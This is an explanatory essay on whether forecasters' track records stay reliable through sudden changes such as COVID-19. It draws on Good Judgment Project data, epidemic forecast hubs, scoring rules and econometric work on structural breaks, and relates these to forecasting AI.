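# Do Forecasting Track Records Hold Up in Unprecedented Times? The Evidence from COVID-19 and What It Means for AI

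## What is forecasting skill, and what makes a regime unprecedented?

A forecast is a stated belief about what will happen. The study of forecasting depends on writing these beliefs down as numbers and checking them afterwards. Meteorologists developed this practice, and epidemiologists, economists and intelligence agencies now use it too. The track record of a person or a model is the set of their scored past forecasts, which people use to decide whose next forecast to believe.

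Most forecasting track records come from periods when the world changed slowly. The COVID-19 pandemic was a sudden change, and it produced a large body of scored forecasts from people and models of many kinds. Forecasting AI poses a similar difficulty, because forecasters with good records on elections or economic data now give probabilities for developments with no close precedent. How much their records should count depends on what those records measured and what kind of change has taken place.

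### Who makes the forecasts

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team in the 2011–2015 forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), by team leaders Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, reports that thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. Superforecasters were the most accurate 2% at the end of each year. The project then grouped them into teams, which is why *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes them as "partly discovered and partly created". Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, recruits new superforecasters through a public website, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team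 of ‘Superforecasters’*.

Kokotajlo (2019) explains in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the tournament questions mostly concerned geopolitical events between a month and a year away, and that the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The record therefore includes few events that nearly everyone thought impossible.

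Subject experts study the topic for a living. In the pandemic, they were epidemiologists, virologists and public health scientists. Researchers usually collect their forecasts through surveys or structured rounds in which the experts estimate, discuss and estimate again. Online crowds are larger, and anyone can join. In *Navigating Uncertainty*, a thesis on human and model forecasts of COVID-19, Bosse (2024) distinguishes platforms such as Metaculus, where users enter probabilities directly, from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where they buy shares in an outcome.

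Epidemic models are computer programs. Mechanistic models simulate how infection passes between people, statistical models extrapolate from patterns in the data, and many models do some of each. They also depend on human judgement, since modellers choose the assumptions and tune the result. During the pandemic, public "forecast hubs" in the United States and Europe collected forecasts from many teams each week and combined them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored the American forecasts of deaths. Professional economists, who forecast growth, inflation and unemployment, provide a comparison from outside epidemiology.

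### How to score a forecast

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, and someone who says 0.8 many times and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16. The original version of the score added the squared differences for both outcomes, "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure. The tournaments used that scale, so Kokotajlo gives the same 80% forecaster a score of 0.32, roughly the middle of the field.

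The score takes its name from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. A little algebra shows why this one works. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

(q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Statisticians call scores with this property proper. The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance and 0.25 for a coin toss. When events that were nearly certain become as uncertain as coin tosses, even a forecaster who always sets q equal to p gets worse scores on average.

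Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell more often when the forecaster had given it a higher probability, but the probabilities did not match the observed frequencies, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. A badly calibrated forecaster may still be right about which days are more likely to have rain.

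For quantities such as next week's deaths, forecasters often give a range and the probability that it will contain the outcome. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges. Good 80% ranges should have 80% coverage, so if a model gives one for each of the 50 American states, about 40 outcomes should fall inside. Ranges too wide to be useful would also contain many outcomes, so epidemiologists use coverage together with a score that penalizes width.

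That score, the interval score, is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range. (The general multiplier is 2/α, where α is the probability left outside the range, here 0.2.) Suppose one forecaster's 80% range for next week's deaths is 100 to 200 and another's is 50 to 300. If 150 people die, the narrow range scores 100 and the wide one 250. If 230 die, the narrow range scores 100 + 10 × 30 = 400, and the wide one still scores 250. The narrow range therefore does better in ordinary weeks but can do much worse in an unusual one.

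The weighted interval score, or WIS, averages this over several ranges and adds the error of the median, the forecaster's middle estimate. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the version that the American hub adopted:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × (interval score) over all K ranges] ÷ (K + ½)

Here y is the outcome and m the median. The hub asked each team for a median and 11 ranges, meant to contain the outcome with probabilities from 10% to 98%. The score is in the same units as the data, and if a forecast is only a median, the score equals the absolute difference between that median and the outcome. It remains the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, according to *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater.

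Different proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently, especially when all the forecasts are badly wrong. Bracher and colleagues compare a fairly spread-out forecast centred on 60 with a tighter one centred on 80, for a count that turns out to be 190. The forecast centred on 60 gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, because its tail is slightly heavier. The forecast centred on 80 gets the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because it came closer. In real data, Bosse found that scoring the logarithms of COVID-19 numbers, so that errors count in proportion to the size of the epidemic, changed the ranking of European forecasters. Any ranking from a crisis therefore depends partly on the scoring rule.

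### Accuracy and skill

Accuracy is how close the forecasts came to what happened. Skill is accuracy relative to a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" applied to the same questions. The distinction matters in meteorology because some weather is easier to predict than other weather. As the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research points out in a guide that the World Meteorological Organization hosts, forecasts can look more accurate merely because the weather was easy. A common formula is

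skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse than the baseline has negative skill.

Suppose a forecaster of hospital bed demand errs by 2 beds on average in calm times and the baseline errs by 3. The forecaster's skill is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. In a crisis, the forecaster errs by 10 beds and the baseline by 20, so skill rises to 1 − 10/20 = 0.5 even though the forecasts are much less accurate. A hospital manager who needs a figure accurate to within 5 beds can no longer use the forecast, but someone choosing between the forecaster and the baseline has more reason than before to choose the forecaster.

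Skill depends heavily on the baseline. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, which gives a skill of 0.55. But nobody would have known in advance that 30% was the right constant. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the baseline always predicts the same number of cases or deaths as in the past week. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, a study of American flu admissions, uses the ensemble already in official use as its baseline, which is much harder to beat.

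The accuracy of simple baselines also varies over time. If weekly cases run 100, 200, 400 and 400, a rule that predicts no change is off by 200 in the third week and correct in the fourth. A rule that predicts continued doubling is correct in the third week and off by 400 in the fourth. A forecaster measured against either rule could appear to gain or lose skill within two weeks without changing how they forecast.

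### Rare events and changed regimes

A regime is a period in which the process that produces outcomes stays roughly the same. A regime change is a lasting change in that process, after which relationships learned from earlier data no longer hold. A surprising outcome alone does not show that the regime has changed, because a stable process also produces extreme outcomes sometimes.

*Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* (Hendry and Mizon, 2014) uses simple probability to distinguish a rare outcome from a shift in the average. Under almost any fixed distribution, the chance of an outcome ten or more standard deviations from the average is at most 1 in 100. If draws are independent, the chance of two in a row is at most 1 in 10,000. When the average itself shifts, however, outcomes gather around the new average, and every one of them looks extreme by the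 old standard. The first extreme outcome looks the same in both cases, so forecasters can tell them apart only from later outcomes, after the forecasts that mattered most have been issued.

A severe flu season is a rare event inside a known regime. Forecasters have decades of winters to learn from, and Bracher and colleagues expected COVID-19 deaths to be harder to predict than seasonal flu for this reason. In March 2020 a new virus was spreading through a population without immunity, and governments imposed restrictions whose effects nobody had measured at that scale. The Imperial College report *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) informed British policy that month. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues wrote that no public health measure so disruptive had been tried for so long and that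 society's response remained unclear. They also thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour without being ordered to.

Their projected death tolls depended heavily on that response. For one assumed rate of transmission, the model gave about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything. Under the various suppression policies, it gave between 8,700 and 98,000 over two years. These are scenarios, statements about what would follow from given assumptions. Nobody can score the 510,000 against the actual toll, because the country did respond. Forecasting the actual toll required predicting the virus, the policy and the public's behaviour together.

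"Unprecedented" is a matter of degree. American cities closed schools, churches and bars in 1918, and for COVID-19 the Imperial team drew on that experience and adapted a model first built for pandemic influenza. Kokotajlo notes that people often call a geopolitical situation unprecedented, dismiss historical averages, and turn out to be wrong. In the Good Judgment Project, thinking in terms of comparable past cases was the only taught principle associated with significantly better forecasts. So the feeling that everything has changed is weak evidence that it has. The better test is whether past relationships no longer hold.

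Some patterns may hold while others break. Hendry and Mizon observe that the average age of death has risen from about 40 to about 80, which would have astonished a medieval forecaster. Yet in rich countries it has risen at a steady rate of close to two days per week since around 1860, except during the First World War and the influenza that followed. Income per head, by contrast, grew by a fraction of a percent a year until the Industrial Revolution and now grows by around 2% a year in rich countries, so its rate of change shifted as well as its level. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, could likewise change both.

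### What it would mean for a track record to hold up

Whether a track record holds up through a regime change is three separate questions, about accuracy, calibration and ranking, because a forecaster can do well on one and badly on another.

Accuracy will very often fall in an unprecedented regime, because a less predictable world increases everyone's errors, including the baseline's. This matters a great deal to anyone who has to act on a forecast, but it doesn't help them decide which forecaster to consult.

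A model's calibration holds up if its stated confidence matches outcomes as well as it did before. A model can have the smallest errors of any and still give 80% ranges that contain only half the outcomes. A reader who knows that the ranges have become too narrow can at least widen them. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) assessed accuracy and calibration separately for the 2021 death forecasts of 22 models.

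Ranking concerns whether the forecasters who were best before are still best afterwards, and only this question directly tests whether a track record shows whom to trust. If two forecasters' errors rise from 2 and 4 to 10 and 20, both have become much worse, but the record still identifies the better one. Suppose instead that Anna's error is 2 in calm weeks and 30 in crisis weeks, while Ben's is 3 and 10. Over 97 calm weeks and three crisis weeks, Anna's error averages 2.84 and Ben's 3.21, so Anna has the better record even though Ben is much more accurate in a crisis. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that pooled results like these lean towards whichever regime supplied the most data.

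Even a stable ranking of forecasters is not enough if none of them beats the baseline, because a simple rule would then outperform the best of them. Bosse also points out that data on past accuracy are usually sparse at the start of an outbreak, because few forecasts can be checked against outcomes yet. Anyone choosing whom to believe in those weeks has to rely on earlier records, usually on other questions.

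## Does past accuracy predict future accuracy in ordinary times?

A track record helps in choosing a forecaster only if accuracy lasts from one set of questions to the next. Before the forecasting tournaments of the 2010s, some scholars doubted that it did, at least in politics. In an earlier study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, asked experts to estimate the probabilities of events up to five years away, such as a coup against Gorbachev or a nonviolent end to apartheid. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance. Sceptics concluded that political forecasts were correct mostly by luck, when the forecaster's existing beliefs happened to match events. If so, the best forecasters of one year should be about average the next.

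### The Good Judgment Project's record

The project could check this because many of the same people answered new questions each year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes the first two years. The project started in September 2011 with 2,246 people, randomly assigned to 12 conditions. The conditions differed in whether people received about 45 minutes of training, and in whether they worked alone, could see the crowd's forecasts, discussed the questions in teams, or traded on a prediction market. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose or leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could revise their answers as often as they liked. They could also skip questions, so the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same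 question. This kept people from ranking higher just by choosing easy questions.

After the first year, the project put the five best people from each condition into five elite teams of 12. In the second year, these superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. On the original Brier scale, where a constant answer of 50% scores 0.5, they averaged 0.25 for forecasts made in a question's first week. Ordinary teams with training averaged 0.40, and untrained people working alone averaged 0.46. In the last week, when more was known, the three scores were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found no sign that the superforecasters had slipped back towards the average, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they held their lead for a second year.

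Published correlations measure how well one year's scores predict the next year's, with 1 meaning perfectly and 0 meaning not at all. Kokotajlo, drawing on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 across all the project's forecasters. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to identify good forecasters, reports lower correlations for positions on the project's leaderboards, 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. For traders on the project's prediction markets, who were ranked by earnings, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18, so past profits were a weaker guide than past Brier scores.

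The same review gives a higher figure, 0.75, for 515 of the project's forecasters, which comes from splitting each person's questions into two random halves and comparing the scores. Both halves came from the same seasons, so each forecaster had about as much free time and followed the same news for both. From one year to the next, people get busier or lose interest, and the questions change. The two groups of forecasters were not identical, so the gap between 0.75 and roughly 0.4 is only a rough measure of how much rankings change over time. Still, the year-to-year figures are the better guide for choosing whom to believe next year.

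### How much of a lead to expect next year

Each forecaster's score is partly skill and partly luck. Skill carries over to the next year and luck does not, so the expected lead next year is only the part that came from skill. On average, the share of a lead that lasts is

variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of luck)

where variance measures how widely forecasters differ. If two years have similar questions, this share equals the correlation between the two years' scores. Suppose a forecaster's Brier score is better than the average by 0.10. If half of that lead was luck, the best guess for next year is a lead of 0.05. With the correlation of 0.65 from Tetlock's book the guess would be 0.065, and with the leaderboard figures it would be about 0.04. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens even when the forecaster is exactly as good as before.

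Luck affects a longer record less. If skill and luck contribute equally to the variance in forecasters' average scores over 25 questions, then over 100 similar questions the variance from luck falls to a quarter of what it was, and the expected share of a lead that lasts rises from 0.5 to 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. A lead of 0.10 would then suggest a lead of 0.08 next year, rather than 0.05.

By this arithmetic, the superforecasters should have lost at least a third of their lead in the second year, but they lost none of it. Kokotajlo also reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If scores followed a bell curve with a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only about a quarter of one year's top 2% would repeat. Working in elite teams probably explains much of the difference. Kokotajlo cites a finding that teams in the project were on average 23% more accurate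 than individuals, and the superforecasters had the best teammates available. The project put all 60 of its top performers into these teams, so there was no equally good group working alone to compare them with. Luck alone can't explain their results, but some of their lasting lead came from how they worked after the project selected them.

### Past accuracy against psychological tests

IARPA later ran a second tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, to find ways of combining human and machine forecasts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used it in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* to study how best to identify good forecasters. Their data from the first season, in 2018, covered 326 volunteers and 188 questions. Their data from the second, in 2019, covered 398 questions and 547 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

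Forecasters who were more accurate on the earlier half of a season's questions tended to be more accurate on the later half. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40 in 2018, depending on the scoring method, and between 0.54 and 0.66 in 2019. The volunteers in 2018 answered about 14 questions each, while the paid workers in 2019 answered about 55. The correlation was higher in 2019, as we would expect if luck affects longer records less.

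Forecasting gets easier as a question's closing date approaches, so a simple average favors people who forecast late. The researchers also calculated scores that adjust for each question's difficulty and the time left. A third method, which they adapted from educational testing, gives more weight to the questions that best separate good forecasters from poor ones.

Before the first season the volunteers had also spent about 51 minutes on 106 test items, which covered numerical reasoning, open-mindedness and knowledge of current affairs. The 2019 forecasters took a shorter version with 36 items. To compare these tests with past accuracy, the researchers scored people on an early block of questions, fitted a statistical model to a middle block, and then checked the model's predictions on a final block. These are the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy:

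| Information used | 2018 volunteers | 2019 paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological tests only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Simple average of past scores | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Past scores adjusted for difficulty and timing | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Adjusted past scores and tests | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The tests helped somewhat when nothing else was available, but adding them did not improve a model that already used properly adjusted past scores.

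In both seasons, past performance became a better guide than the tests once only 20 questions had closed. In 2018, the most useful part of that early record was the number of forecasts a person had made, a sign of effort. Accuracy became the best predictor only after more than 40 questions, and the researchers judged that it clearly improved their model only after 60. In 2019, when everyone had to make at least five forecasts in a session to get paid, accuracy was the best predictor from the start. These counts include all questions that had closed in the tournament, and most people had answered only some of them.

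Even after many questions, much of the difference in accuracy between forecasters remained unexplained. In 2018, the best model accounted for 57% of it after 80 closed questions. In 2019, it accounted for 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200. Forecasters had made about 34 forecasts each by the 80-question mark in 2019, compared with about 203 in 2018. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that close within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. By that standard, a handful of public predictions is too few to judge an expert's accuracy.

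Knowing who is skilled also improves a crowd's forecast, though not by much. In 2018 Himmelstein and colleagues gave more weight to the forecasters their models rated highly, which improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.271 to between 0.236 and 0.251. In 2019 the gain was smaller, from 0.339 to about 0.324.

Credentials predict accuracy less well than a track record does. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite two studies that compared forecasters' accuracy with their h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a scientist's work. One study found no relationship, and the other found a weak one (a correlation of 0.15 between a higher h-index and better scores). In Tetlock's earlier study, experts who were more in demand with the media, government and business tended to be more overconfident.

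### Short questions in fairly stable years

Most of this evidence concerns questions that closed within a few months. Questions in the Good Judgment Project lasted an average of 102 days in the first two years, with a maximum of 418 days, and 68 and 87 days in the two later seasons. Kokotajlo notes that in Tetlock's earlier study the accuracy of experts fell towards chance at about five years. The ranking of those experts was somewhat more stable. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.53 between the experts' calibration on short-range and long-range questions, and of 0.44 for discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that do happen. Rethink Priorities points out that it is still unclear whether short-range skill carries over to long range in general.

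These correlations also measure forecasters only against each other, not against a baseline. According to Kokotajlo, simple extrapolations of past trends beat every group of human experts in Tetlock's earlier study.

Skill carried over between topics, though the topics were mostly political and economic. Kokotajlo quotes a test in which the Good Judgment researchers sorted questions by region, format and length. People who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying ability explained a large part of the pattern. The link was looser among Tetlock's experts, whose calibration inside their specialty had a correlation of 0.39 with their calibration outside it. Himmelstein and colleagues call the narrow range of subjects a shortcoming of their study. They suspect that past accuracy would predict future accuracy even better in fields that the forecasters know well,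 but they haven't tested this.

Many of the questions also had a useful base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Mellers, Stone and colleagues give the example of whether the price of Brent crude oil for November 2011 would exceed $115 a barrel. A numerate forecaster would look at how far the current price was from $115 and how often prices had moved that much over a similar length of time. The project's training taught people to look for such comparisons. After a shock to the oil market, normal past price movements would be a much worse guide, and a forecaster who excelled at using them might lose much of that advantage.

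The crowd was usually a good guide in these years as well. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that forecasters who stayed close to the crowd's average on one set of questions were more accurate on another. The correlation was 0.60, not far below the 0.74 for a forecaster's own past accuracy. Accurate forecasters also tended to revise their forecasts in small steps. Both habits work well when the crowd is roughly right and news arrives gradually. A track record built under those conditions gives little evidence about who would depart from the crowd's forecast in time when it was badly wrong.

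Surprises such as Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 occurred while the tournaments ran. These events changed the answers to some questions but did not affect most of the others, so a year's average score still largely reflected ordinary conditions. The last season of the second tournament ended in November 2019, weeks before the first reports of a new kind of pneumonia in Wuhan. Neither tournament had scored its forecasters through a shock that affected almost every country and market at once.

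## Why might a good track record fail after a sudden change?

Economists have had several large shocks to study, including the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2007–09. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) reviews what they have learned about forecasting in unstable conditions. Methods that forecast well in one period often do poorly in the next. The same could happen to human forecasters, even if they are as able and careful as before.

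### Forecasts that return to the old average

Many forecasting models assume a quantity moves around a long-run average. If unemployment has averaged 5% and rises to 7%, such a model predicts a fall. This works well until the average itself changes, which the economist David Hendry calls a location shift. In Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, he and Jennifer Castle identify such shifts as the basic cause of forecasts that miss by far more than their stated margins.

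Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, demonstrated the effect with artificial data. Each value in their series is 10 plus 0.8 times the previous value, plus random influences that average out to zero. The series therefore moves around 50, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. Partway through they cut the 0.8 to 0.4, and the average drops to about 17. A model fitted to the earlier data still uses 0.8. Leaving out the random influences, the first three periods go like this:

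| Period after the change | Actual value | Model's forecast | Model's miss | Forecast from last value and last change | Its miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 20 too high | 50 | 20 too high |
| 2 | 22 | 34 | 12 too high | 14 | 8 too low |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | 8.8 too high | 15.6 | 3.2 too low |

In periods 2 and 3 the model predicts a rise while the series is falling, because it always predicts a move back towards 50. Its errors shrink, but even after the series settles near 17, the model keeps forecasting about 23.

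The last two columns show a simple fix that Hendry and Mizon recommend. It ignores the old average and forecasts the latest value plus 0.8 times the latest change. It misses the first drop by as much as the model does, because the past data contained no sign of the drop, but it recovers faster. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that several such fixes reduce an elaborate model to a naive rule, and that these rules are often hard to beat.

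Large changes don't always ruin forecasts. When Hendry and Mizon made the same cut from 0.8 to 0.4 in a series that averages zero, the forecasts were barely less accurate. In another run they cut the 0.8, raised the constant from 10 to 50 and left a relevant variable out of the model. The forecasts stayed accurate because the changes offset each other, keeping the average at 100. A sudden change therefore threatens a good track record mainly when it moves the averages that the forecaster relies on.

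Official forecasters have made the same mistake as the model in the table. UK productivity grew more slowly after the financial crisis, but the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official forecasts, kept predicting growth at the pre-2008 rate. On a graph, its successive five-year forecasts all slope the same way, while the line for actual productivity runs below them.

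Crises make such shifts more likely because governments respond with new policies. Rossi cites the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decisions depend on the policies they face. A relationship estimated under one policy may therefore not hold under another.

### Different skills in calm and crisis

In the earlier example, Anna had a better record than Ben even though she was much worse in a crisis. How common crises must be to reverse that ranking depends on the gap between the two forecasters in calm periods and in crises. Suppose forecaster A's predictions of economic growth are off by an average of 0.3 percentage points in calm quarters and 2.4 in crisis quarters, while forecaster B's are off by 0.5 and 1.6. Over ten years with 38 calm quarters and two crisis quarters, A's average error is (38 × 0.3 + 2 × 2.4) ÷ 40 = 0.405 percentage points, and B's is 0.555.

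A beats B by 0.2 in each calm quarter and loses by 0.8 in each crisis quarter. A therefore keeps the better record until crisis quarters make up a fifth of the total, or eight out of 40. Few records contain that many crisis quarters. A is still the right choice for someone who expects the next few years to be calm.

Hendry and Mizon found this trade-off in real data. They fitted a model of UK economic growth to the years 1989–2007 and compared it with a rule that adds half of the latest change to the latest value. In those years the rule's typical error was about 60% larger than the model's. Over the five quarters from the start of 2008, as the economy fell into recession, the rule's error was about half the model's. In their simulations, the gap in stable conditions was smaller than in the UK data, with a typical error of 1.0 for the rule and 0.87 for the model. After a shift in the average,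 the rule's error over the last nine of ten forecasts was 2.0, against 3.8 for the model.

How recently the shock happened also affects which method looks best. In *SynForecast* (2026), three methods forecast 300 artificial monthly series, each with and without a sudden jump. One method repeats the last season, and a jump made it less accurate only if the jump fell within that season. A neural network that sees only the last 18 months did badly when the jump fell within those months and almost as well as usual when the jump was older. A smoothing method that uses the whole history lost a little accuracy from any jump at least six months old. A ranking of the three methods made soon after a jump could therefore differ from one made two years later.

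A long average can also hide errors that cancel out. Rossi cites US inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters. Both were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A standard test of the whole record found no bias, because the errors averaged about zero. When she tested shorter stretches, the bias was clear. She therefore recommends judging forecasts over a moving window instead of by one overall average.

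The professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve also had similar records on economic growth before the financial crisis, so those records were no help in predicting which would do better during it. The professional forecasters then underestimated the recession by more than the Federal Reserve did, but the Federal Reserve was further off in the recovery because it was too optimistic.

Errors also grow when the world becomes less predictable, so a detected failure isn't always a reason to drop a model, as *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) points out.

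### Base rates without comparable cases

A base rate is only as reliable as its reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it, and a sudden change can leave forecasters with very few comparable cases. Suppose that four of the last 40 new infections spread worldwide. A forecaster who gives the next one a 10% chance of doing so is following good practice. But if the new infection spreads before people have symptoms, and only two of the 40 did that, then the 40 cases are a poor comparison and two are too few to give a reliable frequency.

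A sudden change can make a forecast much less accurate. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.09. If the true chance has risen to 50%, the same forecast has an expected score of 0.25 + (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.41. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% would score 0.25.

Large falls in output usually cause serious job losses, and Britain's fall in 2020 was easily the largest on record. An economic model that Castle and Hendry describe therefore predicted a large jump in unemployment. Unemployment rose far less because the government's furlough scheme protected jobs. Past recessions, which had no such scheme, were the wrong comparison. Adding a measure of the scheme to the model brought its forecasts back on track, but only once there were data to estimate the scheme's effect.

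In their 2014 paper on unpredictability, Hendry and Mizon compare ordinary uncertainty to rolling dice, where the next number is unknown but the probabilities can be worked out in advance. This is no longer possible if the process itself shifts unexpectedly. They also show why knowing more may stop helping. In a stable process, a forecaster with less information makes larger errors, but these aren't biased in one direction. After a shift, even a forecaster who uses all the past data will be wrong in a consistent direction. If forecaster A is more accurate than forecaster B in calm times because A follows the news more closely, that advantage may disappear in a crisis.

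### Shared errors and how little one crisis proves

In an ordinary year, questions about a Polish election, the oil price and a missile test have little to do with each other. In March 2020, questions about Italian hospitals, air travel, American unemployment and the Tokyo Olympics all depended on how far the virus would spread. Someone who was pessimistic about the virus, for good reasons or bad, would have been right about most of them.

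Statisticians have a formula for how many independent questions such a set is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of questions, and r is the correlation between a forecaster's luck on one question and on another. With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of questions is 50 ÷ 25.5, or about two. Adding questions barely helps, because the effective number can never rise above two at that correlation. With a correlation of 0.05, the effective number for the same 50 questions would be about 14.

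Correlation between questions greatly reduces how much of a forecaster's lead we should expect to last. Suppose, as in the earlier regression to the mean example, that skill and luck contribute equally to differences in scores over 25 independent questions. If a forecaster had a Brier score lead of 0.10 over 50 independent questions, we would expect a future lead of about 0.067. If those 50 questions had a correlation of 0.5, we would expect a future lead of only about 0.007.

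Combining many forecasters doesn't remove the problem if they all make the same mistake. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources give only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on that information are often "remarkably low". Forecasts from a thousand people who read the same news about a new virus may be only as informative as a few independent forecasts.

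When many people make forecasts, some will be right about a crisis by luck. Rossi repeats an example from the econometrician Halbert White about a dishonest stock market newsletter. The publisher tells half the readers that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then does the same each week with only those who received the correct prediction. If he starts with 1,024 readers, after ten weeks one of them will have seen ten correct predictions in a row.

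Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose 90 economists always forecast inflation close to 2%, and ten others guess wildly between −4% and 8%. If inflation reaches 7%, the closest forecast will almost certainly come from one of the ten, who do worst in most years. Denrell and Fang found evidence for this in two laboratory experiments and in forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the Journal data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, and the experts who had big successes by going against the consensus did worst over the long run. Two crisis quarters aren't enough to tell whether Forecaster B, from the earlier example, is good in a crisis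 or just gloomy all the time.

### Why skill might carry over

There are also good reasons to expect the best forecasters to stay ahead, or even extend their lead. One is that they may update faster. Suppose one forecaster closes 80% of the gap between their estimate and the truth each month, and another closes 40%. Two months after a jump of 1 unit, their errors are 0.04 and 0.36, and the difference would be hard to notice among other errors. Two months after a jump of 100, their errors are 4 and 36. A small lead in calm times could therefore reflect an ability that matters much more in a crisis.

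Evidence from economics supports part of this argument. Castle and Hendry report that forecasters who always updated their models quickly could accurately forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths over the short term in 2020, despite very rapid changes. A quick-updating method they tested on the UK productivity data also cut the typical error from 3.63 to 1.21. After a location shift, forecasters need to admit that they might be wrong and correct the mistakes they find. Good forecasters are more willing than others to do this, according to a review of Tetlock's *Superforecasting* on the blog Slate Star Codex.

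Good forecasters may also be better at judging how uncertain they are. Rossi reports that several studies of economic forecasts, especially around the financial crisis, found that letting the stated uncertainty change over time was crucial. Forecasters who widen their ranges when conditions become volatile gain little from this in calm years, but in a crisis they avoid the heavy interval-score penalties for narrow ranges that miss the outcome.

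General reasoning may also help, since skill in the Good Judgment Project carried over between topics. Rossi also compared the ranges that professional forecasters gave for economic growth with those from a statistical model that allows for changing volatility. The two performed similarly in the early 2000s, but the professionals did better as the financial crisis approached. Their ranges still became poorly calibrated in early 2008, even as their skill relative to the model rose. The comparison treats the professionals as one group, so we can't tell from it whether the best of them stayed the best.

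A track record from calm times can also be useful because it is long. Rossi describes Pesaran and Timmermann's finding that forecasters shouldn't always throw away data from before a break, because older data can bias a forecast but also make it less noisy. The same applies to choosing a forecaster. Under the assumptions used above, 100 independent questions from calm years would be a better guide to someone's skill in a crisis than 50 highly correlated questions from the last crisis, as long as the correlation between calm skill and crisis skill is above about 0.3. If forecasters differ more in skill during a crisis than in calm times, the crisis questions would be more informative.

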